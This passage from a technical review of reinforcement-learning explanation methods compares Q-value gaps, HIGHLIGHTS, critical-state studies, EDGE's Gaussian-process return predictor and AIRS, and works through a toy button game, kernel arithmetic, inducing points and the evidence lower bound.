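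where *A* is the advantage and *B*ₜ is luck, the part of the change in expected return that is due to chance. The button game involves no luck. A win is 1 = 0.9 + 0 + 0 + 0.1 + 0, and a loss is 0 = 0.9 + 0 + 0 − 0.9 + 0. The value function appears only once, as the starting point, and the steps contribute the rest.

An analyst who has only *V* can therefore still get a sensible score by looking at changes. The quantity

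$$r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

equals the advantage when the environment is deterministic, so in the button game it matches RUDDER's credits. Otherwise it also includes luck, as those credits do.

The *Q* gap measures what was at stake in a decision, so it also isn't a contribution. At step 3 it is 1 whether the agent wins or loses. The advantage of the chosen action shows whether the agent gained (0.1) or lost (−0.9) by choosing it.

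Later work has sometimes confused these scores. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests a baseline that ranks steps by *V*(*s*) and cites HIGHLIGHTS and Huang and colleagues for it, although neither paper ranks states that way. The baseline's weak results are therefore not evidence against the *Q* gap. *StateMask* also tests the gap between the best action's value and the agent's own average, taken from research on lazy-MDPs, and reports that its masking method was more faithful than both baselines.

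### HIGHLIGHTS and its user studies

Amir and Amir use the gap to make a short video of an agent's behaviour. Their algorithm runs the agent through 50 games and computes the gap at every state. It keeps the five moments with the largest gaps, each as a clip of 40 states, with a break of 50 states between clips. To avoid filling the video with almost identical clips, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and replaces that one if the new state has a larger gap.

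They tested the summaries on three Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people recruited online watched summaries of two agents side by side and chose one to play for them. Participants earned a 10-cent bonus each time they chose the better agent. Each participant saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, random clips, and clips from the start of the agent's play.

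The odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers saw the strongest agent take risks early and expected it to lose.

In the first study, the advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. When the data were pooled with a second study of 48 people, the advantage was significant for all three pairs. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on plain HIGHLIGHTS only for the hardest pair, 200 and 400 games, where it raised the odds of a correct choice about fourfold. People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first study's comparison of 400 and 2,000 games, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with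 random clips but were no more confident.

These studies show that moments with a large *Q* gap help people judge an agent's skill, but they don't test whether those moments decided the games. Summaries built from such moments can also miss differences between agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability may act alike in the states that both rate as important. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds other criteria to the value gap to show an agent's limitations as well as its capabilities. *From Actions to Words* (2025) still uses the original method as the baseline for its user study.

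### Critical states and trust

Huang and colleagues show users the states that a robot's policy treats as critical, and the action it takes in each, to help them decide whether to trust the robot. If a driving policy's critical states don't include red lights, it may not have learned that it must stop at them. Mistakes in the agent's estimates are useful for this purpose because they can reveal what it hasn't learned, but they are a problem for someone who wants to know which step decided an episode.

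In Huang and colleagues' first study, 72 people judged a Pong policy. Five groups saw hand-assembled sets of critical states, each with at most one flaw, and a sixth group learned only that the policy wins 95% of the time. A wrong action in a critical state significantly lowered all three ratings of the policy, but leaving out a critical state or adding a spurious one did not. Almost half of those who saw a flawless set still chose to take control in a situation they had watched the policy handle correctly.

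The main study used two neural-network policies for highway driving, one trained for 10,000 iterations and one for 3,000. Their crash rates were similar, one per 700 time steps and one per 640, but the weaker policy failed in a few simple traffic situations. Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps from each policy, grouped the most critical 10% into ten clusters, and took the most critical state from each cluster. Sixty people saw these ten states, random states, or a minute of continuous driving.

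Only the people who saw critical states took control significantly more often from the weaker policy than from the better one (*p* = 0.001). They also tended to rate the better policy as more trustworthy, but this difference was not significant. The study had 20 people per group and tested only one pair of policies, so the result needs repeating.

### Reading importance from the policy

Action probabilities indicate importance only if the agent acts at random when nothing depends on its choice. Ordinary training does not encourage this, and the button agent loses nothing by preferring green at every step. Huang and colleagues therefore train their policies with a bonus for randomness, equal to α times the policy's entropy at each step. With α = 0.455, the best policy for the button game presses green with probability 0.9 at step 3 and 0.5 elsewhere. The difference between the two actions'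 probabilities is then 0.8 at step 3 and zero at the other steps.

Even with this training, they found *Q* more reliable, because a policy can exploit quirks of the environment to look random. For example, if a simulator caps the steering angle, a policy can choose at random among commands beyond the cap, and the car will take the same path every time.

In language-model agents, critical states may have higher entropy, whereas Huang and colleagues look for low entropy. *CARL* (2025) examines an agent that answers questions by searching the web, using 294 states from 70 tasks. Resampling the agent's action made almost no difference to the outcome in more than half of the states, while in about 10% the reward had a standard deviation above 0.4. Entropy was higher in the critical states. The measure may explain part of the conflict, because resampling changes nothing in a state where the agent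 always picks the same action, even if another action would have been much worse.

One remedy is to calibrate a quick score against actual drops in return. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) defines *true criticality* as the expected drop in return when random actions replace the agent's own for *n* steps. In the button game, one random press at step 3 lowers the expected return from 0.9 to 0.5, so the true criticality there is 0.4.

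Grushin and colleagues estimate this drop by repeated simulation and record how it varies with a quick score based on the agent's preferences. They can then use the score alone to estimate a *safety margin*, the number of random actions the agent can probably take before its loss exceeds a chosen limit. In the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of the agent's losses fell within the lowest 5% of margins. This suggests that an imperfect score can be good enough to help a supervisor decide when to pay attention, although calibrating it requires a simulator.

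The policy can also be used to find where the agent is heading. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2023) finds the most likely paths between states under the policy and groups closely connected states together. Within each group, it selects *strategic states*, which lie on many of the paths out of the group. In a grid of four rooms, the groups almost match the rooms and the strategic states are the doorways. In a user study with 32 usable responses, people were asked whether a Pac-Man policy was trying to eat food or hunt a ghost. They did significantly better with strategic states than with decision-tree rules. However, the agent may be heading for a doorway even if its choice there has little effect on the return.

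### Ranking whole trajectories

Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, extend the *Q* gap to whole episodes. They multiply the gap at each step by a second factor *R* and average the products:

$$I_\tau = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\max_a Q(s_t,a) - \min_a Q(s_t,a)\Big]\,R(s_t,a_t).$$

Their preferred factor, V-Goal, is |*V*(*s*ₜ)/*V*(*s*_goal)|. It measures "goal affinity", meaning how close the agent's expected return is to the value of the goal state.

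They collected episodes throughout training so the data would include good and bad runs. In Acrobot, the agent swings a jointed arm up to a target height as quickly as it can, and in LunarLander it lands a spacecraft within 1,000 steps. The table gives averages for the top five episodes under some of the scores they tried.

| Score | Acrobot reward | Acrobot steps | LunarLander reward | LunarLander steps |
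|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Q* gap alone | −69.0 | 70.0 | 116.87 | 1,000 |
| Gap × confidence of the policy | −72.2 | 73.2 | 121.27 | 871 |
| Gap × advantage over the average action | −69.0 | 70.0 | 188.12 | 433.2 |
| Gap × *V*, scaled by its range | −69.0 | 70.0 | 120.59 | 1,000 |
| Gap × V-Goal | −67.8 | 68.8 | 207.13 | 319.2 |

V-Goal makes little difference in Acrobot but a large difference in LunarLander, where the plain gap favours runs that used up the time limit. However, *V* scaled by its range hardly helps, so the benefit depends on exactly how the score uses *V*.

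The comparison also provides little evidence about individual steps. The rewards were already known, so sorting by reward would have found the best episodes directly. A score that includes *V* can be expected to favour successful runs because *V* estimates the return, but this isn't guaranteed. In the button game, the goal value is 1 and only step 3 has a gap, so won and lost episodes both score 0.9 ÷ 4 = 0.225.

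In their second, more informative experiment, Clifford and colleagues took the episode with the best outcome from the top-ranked episodes and went through it state by state. At each state, they replaced the original action with another and let the policy finish the episode. With V-Goal, every alternative took longer than the original in Acrobot and earned less in LunarLander. With the plain gap, some alternatives did better than the original, so the chosen episode was a poor example of optimal behaviour.

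The ranking is of little use once an agent is fully trained. Clifford and colleagues report that an optimal agent's episodes are nearly identical in quality, and suggest looking for the few critical states within a single episode instead. The *Q* gap is better suited to this than return predictors are. Return predictors learn nothing from a button agent that always wins, but the true gap at step 3 would still be 1. The agent's estimate of that gap may be inaccurate, though, because an agent that never presses red gets no new evidence about the return from pressing it.

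### Errors, neighbouring steps and missing *Q*-values

Taking a maximum and a minimum exaggerates errors in the estimates. Suppose the choice of action makes no difference in some state, but each *Q*-value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The gap between the highest and lowest *Q*-values should be zero, but it averages 0.06 with two actions and 0.18 with 18, the full set of Atari joystick actions. An error that raises every action's value equally does not affect the gap.

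The network's design also affects the gap. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, added a layer that shares values between the actions in a state, without changing the training algorithm. Across 57 Atari games, the layer improved overall performance, widened the gaps between actions and greatly reduced overestimated values. A threshold that suits one agent may therefore be wrong for another. Poorly trained agents may also fail to recognise the states that matter. Amir and Amir suggest combining the estimates of several agents.

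Neighbouring steps often get nearly the same score. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the value function, which tends to give similar values to consecutive states. The definition of *Q* also contributes, because it assumes that the agent returns to its policy after a single action. In Pong, one wrong move while the ball is far away does no harm if the agent corrects it on the next step, but ten in a row might lose the point. The gap can therefore stay close to zero throughout a stretch of play that decides the game. True criticality avoids this problem if *n* is large enough.

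Many agents have no *Q*, because policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly and often learn only *V* alongside them. Huang and colleagues suggest recovering *Q* by trying each action for one step and adding the value of the state it leads to, which requires a simulator. Clifford and colleagues, whose agents were also trained with a policy-gradient method, divided continuous states into discrete cells and filled a table of *Q*-values from the agent's value network, which adds another approximation. With only recordings and *V*, an analyst can measure how the expected return changed after the action the agent took, but not what the other actions would have been worth.

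## Fitting a return predictor with readable weights

An analyst who has recordings but no value estimates can still fit a return predictor. EDGE, built by Guo and colleagues, has its readable weights at the end of the model, unlike attention and rationale networks. It converts each step of an episode into a single number and predicts the return from a weighted sum of these numbers. No further network follows the weights, so a step with a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum. What information each step's number contains is less clear, and this causes most of the difficulties in reading EDGE's weights.

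### From steps to embeddings

The first part of the model compresses the recordings. In Pong, an image network processes each screen, and every action has its own learned list of 16 numbers. In You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend, where states and actions are already lists of numbers, fully connected networks process both.

A recurrent network then processes the compressed steps. Its memory after step *t* is the embedding *h*ₜ, which depends on that step and all earlier ones. After the last step, a small extra network converts the final embedding into an *episode embedding* *e* of the same length, which summarises the whole episode, including how it ended.

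### Gaussian processes

EDGE next needs a function that maps embeddings to single numbers. A Gaussian process starts with a probability distribution over such functions and uses the data to narrow it, whereas an ordinary neural network would learn a single function. By the standard definition (Broderick, 2026), the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The mean of the starting distribution is usually set to zero, so that distribution depends only on the kernel, which gives the covariance between the function's values at any two inputs.

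EDGE uses the squared-exponential kernel. For inputs that are single numbers, it is

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\Big).$$

The length-scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be before their function values become nearly unrelated. The covariance between the function values depends only on the difference between the inputs. Rasmussen and Williams (2006) call this property stationarity in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*.

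Take two inputs that lie one length-scale apart. Their covariance is e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61, and each value has a variance of 1, so the covariance matrix is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.61 \\ 0.61 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose we observe that the function equals 2 at the first input. The expected value at the second input then rises from 0 to 0.61 × 2 ≈ 1.21, and its variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.61² ≈ 0.63. If the inputs were three length-scales apart, the covariance would be only 0.01, so the expected value would rise to only 0.02 and the variance would stay at almost exactly 1. An observation therefore changes estimates at nearby inputs much more than at distant ones.

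With more inputs the matrix grows, but every entry comes from the same formula. The slides *Lecture 3 Gaussian Processes* show the matrix for ten evenly spaced inputs. Its first row begins 1.00, 0.88, 0.61, 0.32, 0.14, 0.04, which are the kernel's values when neighboring inputs are half a length-scale apart.

Applying this kernel directly to game screens would work badly, because two Pong screens can have almost identical pixels even though the ball is within the paddle's reach in only one of them. Guo and colleagues therefore apply it to the embeddings. Training adjusts the recurrent network and the kernel together, so that steps end up close if treating them alike helps to predict the return. Because an embedding has several coordinates, a matrix of learned scales replaces the single length-scale.

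### One kernel for steps and one for episodes

EDGE adds two Gaussian processes:

$$f = \alpha_t f_t + \alpha_e f_e .$$

The subscript *t* in *f*ₜ stands for "time step" and *e* for "episode". The step component *f*ₜ takes the embedding *h*ₜ as its input, and the episode component *f*ₑ takes *e*. The learned numbers αₜ and αₑ set how much each contributes. For step *t* of episode *i* and step *k* of episode *j*, the covariance is

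$$\alpha_t^2\,k_t\big(h_t^{(i)},h_k^{(j)}\big)+\alpha_e^2\,k_e\big(e^{(i)},e^{(j)}\big).$$

For example, suppose αₜ² and αₑ² are both 0.5 and the embeddings of two steps are one length-scale apart. If the steps belong to the same episode, the episode kernel equals 1 and the covariance is 0.5 × 0.61 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.80. If they belong to two episodes whose embeddings are three length-scales apart, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.61 + 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.31.

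Guo and colleagues model both kinds of similarity because they expect an agent's episodes to depend on each other. The agent follows one policy throughout, so it meets similar situations repeatedly, and whole games fall into types. Sharing information between episodes is useful because each episode supplies only one label. If a certain kind of rally often precedes a win, the step kernel applies that pattern to every similar rally in the data.

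The EDGE paper credits much of the method's performance to these correlations between episodes, and argues that attention and rationale networks cannot capture them. But the difference is smaller than it sounds, because a recurrent network applies the same parameters to every episode and so also tends to treat similar episodes alike, even without an explicit covariance between them. The paper's sensitivity tests vary the size of the approximation and the strength of a penalty on the weights but keep both kernels, so they can't show how much the episode kernel contributes.

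The Pong recordings alone contain 21,500 × 200 = 4.3 million steps, too many for an exact Gaussian process. Guo and colleagues approximate the process with inducing points, a small set of learned inputs, and train the model by maximising the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

### The readout and its weights

Write *F*ₜ for the value of *f* at step *t* of an episode. When the return is a continuous quantity, EDGE predicts it by linear regression:

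$$\hat y = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t F_t .$$

The weights *w*₁, …, *w*_T are the importance scores. They are the same for every episode, so Guo and colleagues call them a global explanation.

For games that end in a win or a loss, each outcome has its own list of weights and its own weighted sum, and a softmax function turns the two sums into probabilities. With two outcomes this reduces to

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(W_{\text{win},t}-W_{\text{loss},t}\big)F_t\Big),$$

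where σ is again the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Guo and colleagues treat each list as the explanation for its outcome, so a won episode and a lost one can have different critical steps. The formula suggests more caution, since the prediction depends only on the difference between the lists. A difference of 2 at step 3 could come from weights of 2 and 0, of 1 and −1, or of 0 and −2. The first pair makes step 3 look important only for wins and the last only for losses, yet all three give the same predictions. The difference is therefore the safer score.

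To make the explanation shorter, Guo and colleagues add a lasso penalty, λ∑|*w*ₜ|, which grows with the total size of the weights and so favours solutions with many weights close to zero. They set λ to 0.1 for Pong and 0.01 for the other games. On Kick-And-Defend they also tried values from 0.00001 to 0.1. Larger values generally improved the explanations and hardly affected prediction accuracy.

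The lasso penalty helps when a step's number hardly varies. If *F*₁ is the same in every episode, a large *w*₁ only adds a constant to the prediction and doesn't help to tell wins from losses, so the penalty pushes it toward zero. An analyst can also multiply each weight by the standard deviation of *F*ₜ across episodes, so that a large weight on a nearly constant number doesn't look important.

However, training can reduce the penalty without making the explanation any shorter. Doubling αₜ and αₑ doubles every *F*ₜ, and halving every weight then restores the original predictions at half the penalty. The size of a weight is therefore informative only in comparison with other weights in the same fitted model.

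### The four-step game

In the button game, only the press at step 3 affects the return, and the lamp at step 4 shows whether that press was correct. The following reasoning is based on EDGE's equations, not on an experimental result.

With αₑ = 0 and αₜ = 1, the predictor uses only the step component. The embedding *h*₃ contains the press at step 3, and *h*₄ contains the lamp. Training can find a function *f*ₜ that equals 1 after a correct press or when the lamp is lit, and 0 after a wrong press or when the lamp is dark. The weights (0, 0, 1, 0) then predict every return correctly, as do (0, 0, 0, 1) and every mixture (0, 0, *w*, 1 − *w*). The lasso penalty is the same for all *w* from 0 to 1.

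Hiding the lamp from the model wouldn't solve this, since *h*₄ can also contain the press at step 3. However, the step component can't credit a step with what happens later. *h*₁ contains only the first press, which is independent of the third, so with all the weight on step 1, the best possible prediction is 0.9 for every episode.

The episode component removes this limit. Since *e* is the same at every step of an episode, so is *f*ₑ(*e*), and the prediction becomes

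$$\hat y = \alpha_t\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t f_t(h_t)\;+\;\alpha_e f_e(e)\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t .$$

The second term depends only on the sum of the weights, regardless of which steps they fall on. Suppose that *f*ₑ equals 1 for won episodes and 0 for lost ones, which is possible because *e* summarises the whole episode. With αₑ = 1 and αₜ = 0, any weights that sum to 1 predict perfectly:

| Weights | Prediction from the step component | Prediction from the episode component |
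|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | always correct | always correct |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | always correct | always correct |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.9 at best | always correct |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | depends on all four steps | always correct |

The lasso penalty doesn't distinguish between these rows, because the absolute weights sum to 1 in each. A model with the third row's weights would identify the first press as the only critical step, even though that press has no effect in the game.

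Whether this happens in practice depends on what *e* learns to represent. Guo and colleagues examined the correlations among 40 episodes of each game. In Pong and Kick-And-Defend, the episodes formed two clusters, one of wins and one of losses. In You-Shall-Not-Pass there were more clusters, but nearly all the episodes within each had the same result. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model captures the joint effect of episodes. It is also evidence that *e* contains the result, which allows a weight on an irrelevant step to predict the return.

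The clusters don't prove that EDGE's weights are wrong. The step component may still do most of the predicting, and EDGE's scores did better than those of the other methods in tests that changed the agent's actions. An easy check would be to refit the model without the episode component and see whether the same steps keep the highest weights. If they don't, the original scores depended on a component that doesn't distinguish between steps. If the same steps do keep the highest weights, the choice between press and lamp is still open.

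Fitting the model several times from different random starting points could help with that choice. If the weights moved from the press to the lamp between runs, that would reveal the ambiguity. Stable weights wouldn't rule it out, however, because the training procedure might consistently put the weight on the lamp.

EDGE's uncertainty estimates don't cover this problem. The Gaussian process gives a variance for each *F*ₜ and for the predicted return, but training produces only a single estimate of each weight. Guo and colleagues list this as a limitation and propose learning a probability distribution over the weights in future work. In the button game, such a distribution would ideally spread over all the mixtures of steps 3 and 4, showing the analyst that the recordings aren't enough to choose between them.

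The later *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) uses the variance of EDGE's additive Gaussian process instead of the weights. It fits the process to 20,000 episodes per game, then flags steps with unusually high variance as a sign that a hidden trigger has changed the agent's behaviour. This can work because, as in the two-input example, the variance falls close to familiar inputs and stays near 1 far from them. Since *e* comes from the final embedding and doesn't exist until the episode is over, *PolicyGuard* scores a step during a game by attaching the endings of recorded episodes to the steps played so far.

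### One weight per step number

Even weights that avoid the lamp and the episode embedding are limited, because *w*₅₀ applies to step 50 of every episode, whatever the agent is doing then.

In a variant of the button game, a sign at step 1 shows whether the press at step 2 or step 3 will count, each half the time. The embedding *h*₃ contains the sign and both presses, so the weights (0, 0, 1, 0) can predict every return correctly. But they would lead an analyst to blame step 3 for every loss, including those caused by a wrong press at step 2. No fixed list of weights can be right for both types of episode, because the critical step differs between them.

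How much this matters depends on the game. Guo and colleagues remark that an agent's episodes usually start from similar states and continue under the same policy, which keeps their early steps roughly comparable. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, both players start in the same arrangement and run at each other, so step 50 probably means something similar across episodes. Rallies in Pong end at different times, so a high weight on step 150 might fall on a hit in one episode and a moment of waiting in the next.

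Guo and colleagues' examples look plausible to a human viewer. In a won game of Pong, the highest scores fall on the steps where the agent hits the ball. In a lost game, they fall on the last few steps, when the agent misses the ball. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent lost because it was out of position. But if the ball was already out of reach, those last steps resemble the lamp. They reveal the loss, but the decision that put the paddle in the wrong place came earlier.

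### Explaining a single episode

Guo and colleagues offer two ways to adapt the global weights to one episode. The first uses the step kernel. The analyst starts with the steps that have the highest global weights, finds the other steps in the episode that correlate strongly with them, and reports the whole group. This assumes that highly correlated steps tend to have a joint effect on the result. Strong correlations were concentrated in the last few steps of lost episodes and were more scattered in won episodes.

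Two highly correlated steps have similar embeddings, and hence similar values of *f*ₜ, but changing the agent's actions at those steps may not have similar effects. In the button game, a model that puts all its weight on step 3 is correct. But since *h*₃ and *h*₄ both reveal the result, they may lie close together, say half a length-scale apart, with a correlation of 0.88. The local explanation would then add step 4, the lamp, to a global explanation that was already correct. In longer games, consecutive embeddings of a recurrent network are often similar, so the group may consist mainly of the neighbours of each highly weighted step.

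The second way replaces the fixed weights with the output of another small network. For each step, the model joins *h*ₜ and *e* and sums their coordinates to get one number. The small network takes these *T* numbers and returns a weight for each step and outcome. The rest of the model stays the same, so the readout is still a weighted sum, but the weights differ between episodes.

Flexible weights bring back an old problem. If they could change sharply in response to tiny changes in the episode, the weighted sum would no longer behave like a linear model, and its weights would explain little. Guo and colleagues therefore add a local-linearity penalty. With *C* for the list of *T* numbers, φ for the weight network and ε for a small random disturbance, it is

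$$L = \big\lVert \varphi(C)-\varphi(C+\varepsilon)\big\rVert_1 .$$

The penalty is small when similar episodes get nearly the same weights, so the model behaves like an ordinary linear regression around each episode. This variant is used only for win-or-loss games, because in regression tasks it would make the exact likelihood hard or impossible to compute.

The penalty compares an episode only with its close neighbours, so it can miss weights that encode the result. In the button game, suppose *F*₁ equals 1 in every episode and the weight network gives step 1 a weight of 1 in won games and 0 in lost ones. The weighted sum, used as a score for a win, then separates wins from losses perfectly, even though *F*₁ contains no information. The penalty can still be close to zero if won and lost episodes lie far apart. A rationale network can leak the result through its choice of steps in a similar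 way.

Adding up the coordinates also loses information, since the embeddings (2, −1) and (0, 1) both sum to 1. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the variant was slightly less faithful than the fixed weights and never predicted better. They suspect overfitting and use the fixed weights in all their applications.

### Two criticisms in StateMask

In *StateMask*, Cheng and colleagues object that EDGE's statistical model is ineffective for agents with long episodes, and that EDGE needs a new, independent model for every new episode. They attribute both objections to the EDGE paper itself.

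The second objection doesn't match EDGE as published. Guo and colleagues fit one model to all of an agent's training episodes and then read the explanation from its weights. One pass through the Pong training data took them 7 minutes and 20 seconds, while explaining an episode took only 0.002 seconds, too little time for a new fit. A new *agent* does need a new model, but *StateMask* also trains a separate mask for each agent. The error is surprising because three of EDGE's four authors also co-wrote *StateMask*.

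The objection about long episodes is more plausible, although Guo and colleagues don't raise it when they discuss EDGE's limitations. They say only that games with more players may need a model with more capacity. Their episodes had at most 200 steps. In a longer game, the recurrent network has to keep more events in the same small hidden state, and the readout has to learn more weights from one label per episode. Misalignment between episodes can also build up over more steps.

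As evidence, Cheng and colleagues point to the Chinese card game DouDizhu and the strategy game StarCraft II, where their masking method had a significant advantage over EDGE. But both games are also far more complex than Pong, and DouDizhu players can't see each other's cards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of episode length. Cheng and colleagues also blame the model's limited capacity and its errors in predicting the return. A fairer test would vary only the length of the episodes within the same game.

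### AIRS: weights that depend on the step

In *AIRS*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023) make almost the opposite complaint, that EDGE's explanations are too general to debug a single run. Their concern is security, where an analyst may need to know why a particular attack failed. AIRS also predicts the final reward from recordings, but without a Gaussian process, and its weights vary from episode to episode.

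Yu and colleagues start from a plain linear model that compresses each state to one number and gives each step a fixed weight. They find three faults with it. It ignores the order of events, its weights describe the whole collection of episodes instead of the one in question, and its linear compression discards too much of a complicated state. AIRS replaces each part with a neural network. A recurrent network turns the states into embeddings *x*ₜ, a network *g* reduces each embedding to one number, and a network θ computes its weight:

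$$\hat r = \sum_{t} \theta(x_t)\,g(x_t) + b .$$

Training minimises the squared error of the predicted reward plus a stability penalty. The penalty pushes the model's gradient towards the one it would have if the weights were constants, so similar episodes should get similar weights. The importance of a step is the absolute value |θ(*x*ₜ)|, which measures how much the step is supposed to matter but not whether it helped or hurt.

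AIRS also computes the correlation between the state at each step and the final reward, and gives the steps with the lowest correlations a score of zero. Yu and colleagues reason that a state uncorrelated with the final reward appears in most episodes and does not affect the result.

Reasoning again from the equations, we can see that AIRS would miss the button press in the button game. It takes only states as input, so the lamp is the only useful information it has, and the filter removes the first three steps because their states never vary. EDGE could have found the press because its input includes actions. In many real tasks, the next state shows the effect of an action, so leaving out actions would shift the score by one step and do little harm.

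The filter can also remove steps that matter only in combination. Suppose the agent presses at random, the state displays each press, and the agent wins whenever its presses at steps 2 and 3 match. The two presses together determine the reward, but neither correlates with it on its own.

AIRS also has the problem that several weightings can be equally good. Only the product θ(*x*ₜ)*g*(*x*ₜ) affects the prediction, so a step's weight can double if *g* halves. Training could even settle on θ = 1 for every step, so that the predictions depend only on *g*. They could still be perfect, and the stability penalty would be zero because the weights are constant. Every step that passed the filter would then count as equally important.

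Yu and colleagues tested AIRS on four tasks: driving a simulated car, altering Android malware until a detector no longer recognises it, mining cryptocurrency while deciding when to reveal withheld blocks, and spreading through a simulated company network, with two layouts tested. They replaced the agent's actions at the top-scoring steps with random ones and divided the resulting change in reward by the change from doing the same at randomly chosen steps. A ratio above 1 means that the top-scoring steps affect the reward more than randomly chosen ones.

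AIRS had the highest ratio on every task, although its lead was small in one of the network layouts. The comparison included attention, three gradient methods, HIGHLIGHTS and the critical states of Huang and colleagues, but not EDGE. The method closest to EDGE was a recurrent network with a linear regression on top, which has fixed weights like EDGE but no Gaussian process. It was less faithful than AIRS, which supports using weights that depend on the episode but does not show that AIRS would beat EDGE. Across ten training runs with different random seeds, though, the linear regression gave the most consistent scores, followed by AIRS.

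The filter mattered a good deal. On the mining task, the ratio stayed high when the filter kept between one third and two thirds of the steps, but dropped quickly for every method when it kept them all. The ratio also fell below 1 when the filter kept almost none, so correlation alone was not a sufficient guide. The scores could also identify only a limited number of steps. When Yu and colleagues randomised 30% of the steps in the driving task, every method did worse than chance. They suggest that a car can't survive that many random actions in a row, wherever they occur.

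Explaining a single episode can help diagnose a failure. In one failed run on the network task, AIRS gave its highest score to a step in the middle. Yu and colleagues replayed the run, replaced that action with a random one, and let the agent continue. It then took over the whole network. The score had identified a step to test, and the replay showed that the action there made a difference. In the original run, the agent had kept attacking machines it already controlled. Yu and colleagues traced this habit to the design of the reward, which gave credit for attacks between captured machines and no penalty for the time they took.

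## Making the Gaussian-process model affordable

A Gaussian process uses the covariance between every pair of data points, and in EDGE each time step is a data point. The You-Shall-Not-Pass recordings contain 31,900 episodes of 200 steps, or 6.38 million points. Their covariance matrix would have about 4.1 × 10¹³ entries and take up about 163 terabytes at 4 bytes per entry.

Even with enough storage, the computation would take too long. Fitting the model requires the inverse and the determinant of this matrix, and the time needed to compute both grows with the cube of the number of points. The usual method is the Cholesky decomposition, which factors a covariance matrix into a triangular matrix *L* times its transpose. Here it would take about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 100 days on a processor that performs 10¹³ operations per second. Training changes the kernel at every update, so each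 update would need a new decomposition.

*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) puts the practical limit for exact inference at about 10,000 points, which is 50 episodes of this game. Guo and colleagues avoid this limit by using *inducing points*. For You-Shall-Not-Pass they use 600, so the matrix they have to invert has 360,000 entries and fits into 1.4 megabytes.

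### Inducing points

An inducing point is an invented input at which the model represents the function's value. If the function is smooth, its values at a few hundred well-placed inputs nearly determine its values everywhere else. Training optimizes the positions of these inputs along with the model's other parameters. Titsias introduced this form of the method in 2009, and *Gaussian Processes for Big Data* (Hensman, Fusi and Lawrence, 2013) extended it to data sets with millions of points.

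In EDGE, an inducing point is a step embedding joined to an episode embedding, with 16 numbers in total for You-Shall-Not-Pass and 8 for Pong. It doesn't have to match any moment that occurred in a game, so a list of inducing points is not an explanation.

Write *f* for the function's values at all recorded steps and *u* for its values at the inducing points. Before the model sees any returns, the two are jointly normal:

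$$\begin{pmatrix} f \\ u \end{pmatrix} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\; \begin{pmatrix} K_{ff} & K_{fu} \\ K_{uf} & K_{uu} \end{pmatrix}\right).$$

*K*_ff is the impossible matrix, with 6.38 million rows, while *K*_uu has only 600. The standard rule for conditioning a normal distribution then gives

$$p(f\mid u) = \mathcal{N}\!\big(K_{fu}K_{uu}^{-1}u,\;\; K_{ff} - K_{fu}K_{uu}^{-1}K_{uf}\big).$$

The mean is the best guess at *f* given *u*, and the covariance describes the uncertainty that remains. Only *K*_uu needs to be inverted. *K*_ff still appears, but training needs only small blocks of it.

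Take the earlier pair of inputs one length-scale apart, and let the first be an inducing point at 0 and the second a data point at 1. The best guess at the data point is 0.607*u*, and the leftover variance is

$$1 - \big(e^{-1/2}\big)^2 = 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.632 .$$

Knowing *u* exactly therefore removes only 37% of the uncertainty at the data point. The other 63% comes from how the function changes between 0 and 1, about which *u* gives no information. Moving the inducing point to 0.5 would reduce the leftover variance to 0.221, and moving it to 1 would eliminate it. With 600 inducing points for millions of steps, some leftover variance is unavoidable unless the steps fall into a small number of groups of similar steps.

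### The evidence lower bound

Ideally, training on the recorded returns *y* would maximise log *p*(*y*), the log of the probability that the model assigns to them after averaging over all possible functions. That average requires too much computation, so variational inference replaces the exact posterior, the distribution of *f* and *u* given the returns, with a simpler distribution *q*, and adjusts *q* to match the posterior as closely as possible.

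Guo and colleagues use the standard choice,

$$q(f,u) = p(f\mid u)\,q(u), \qquad q(u) = \mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma).$$

The returns can change what the model believes about *u*. Given *u*, its beliefs about *f* stay as they were before it saw any returns. To get a bound, multiply and divide by *q* inside the average:

$$\log p(y) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(y\mid f)\,p(f\mid u)\,p(u)}{p(f\mid u)\,q(u)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(f)}\big[\log p(y\mid f)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(u)\,\|\,p(u)\big].$$

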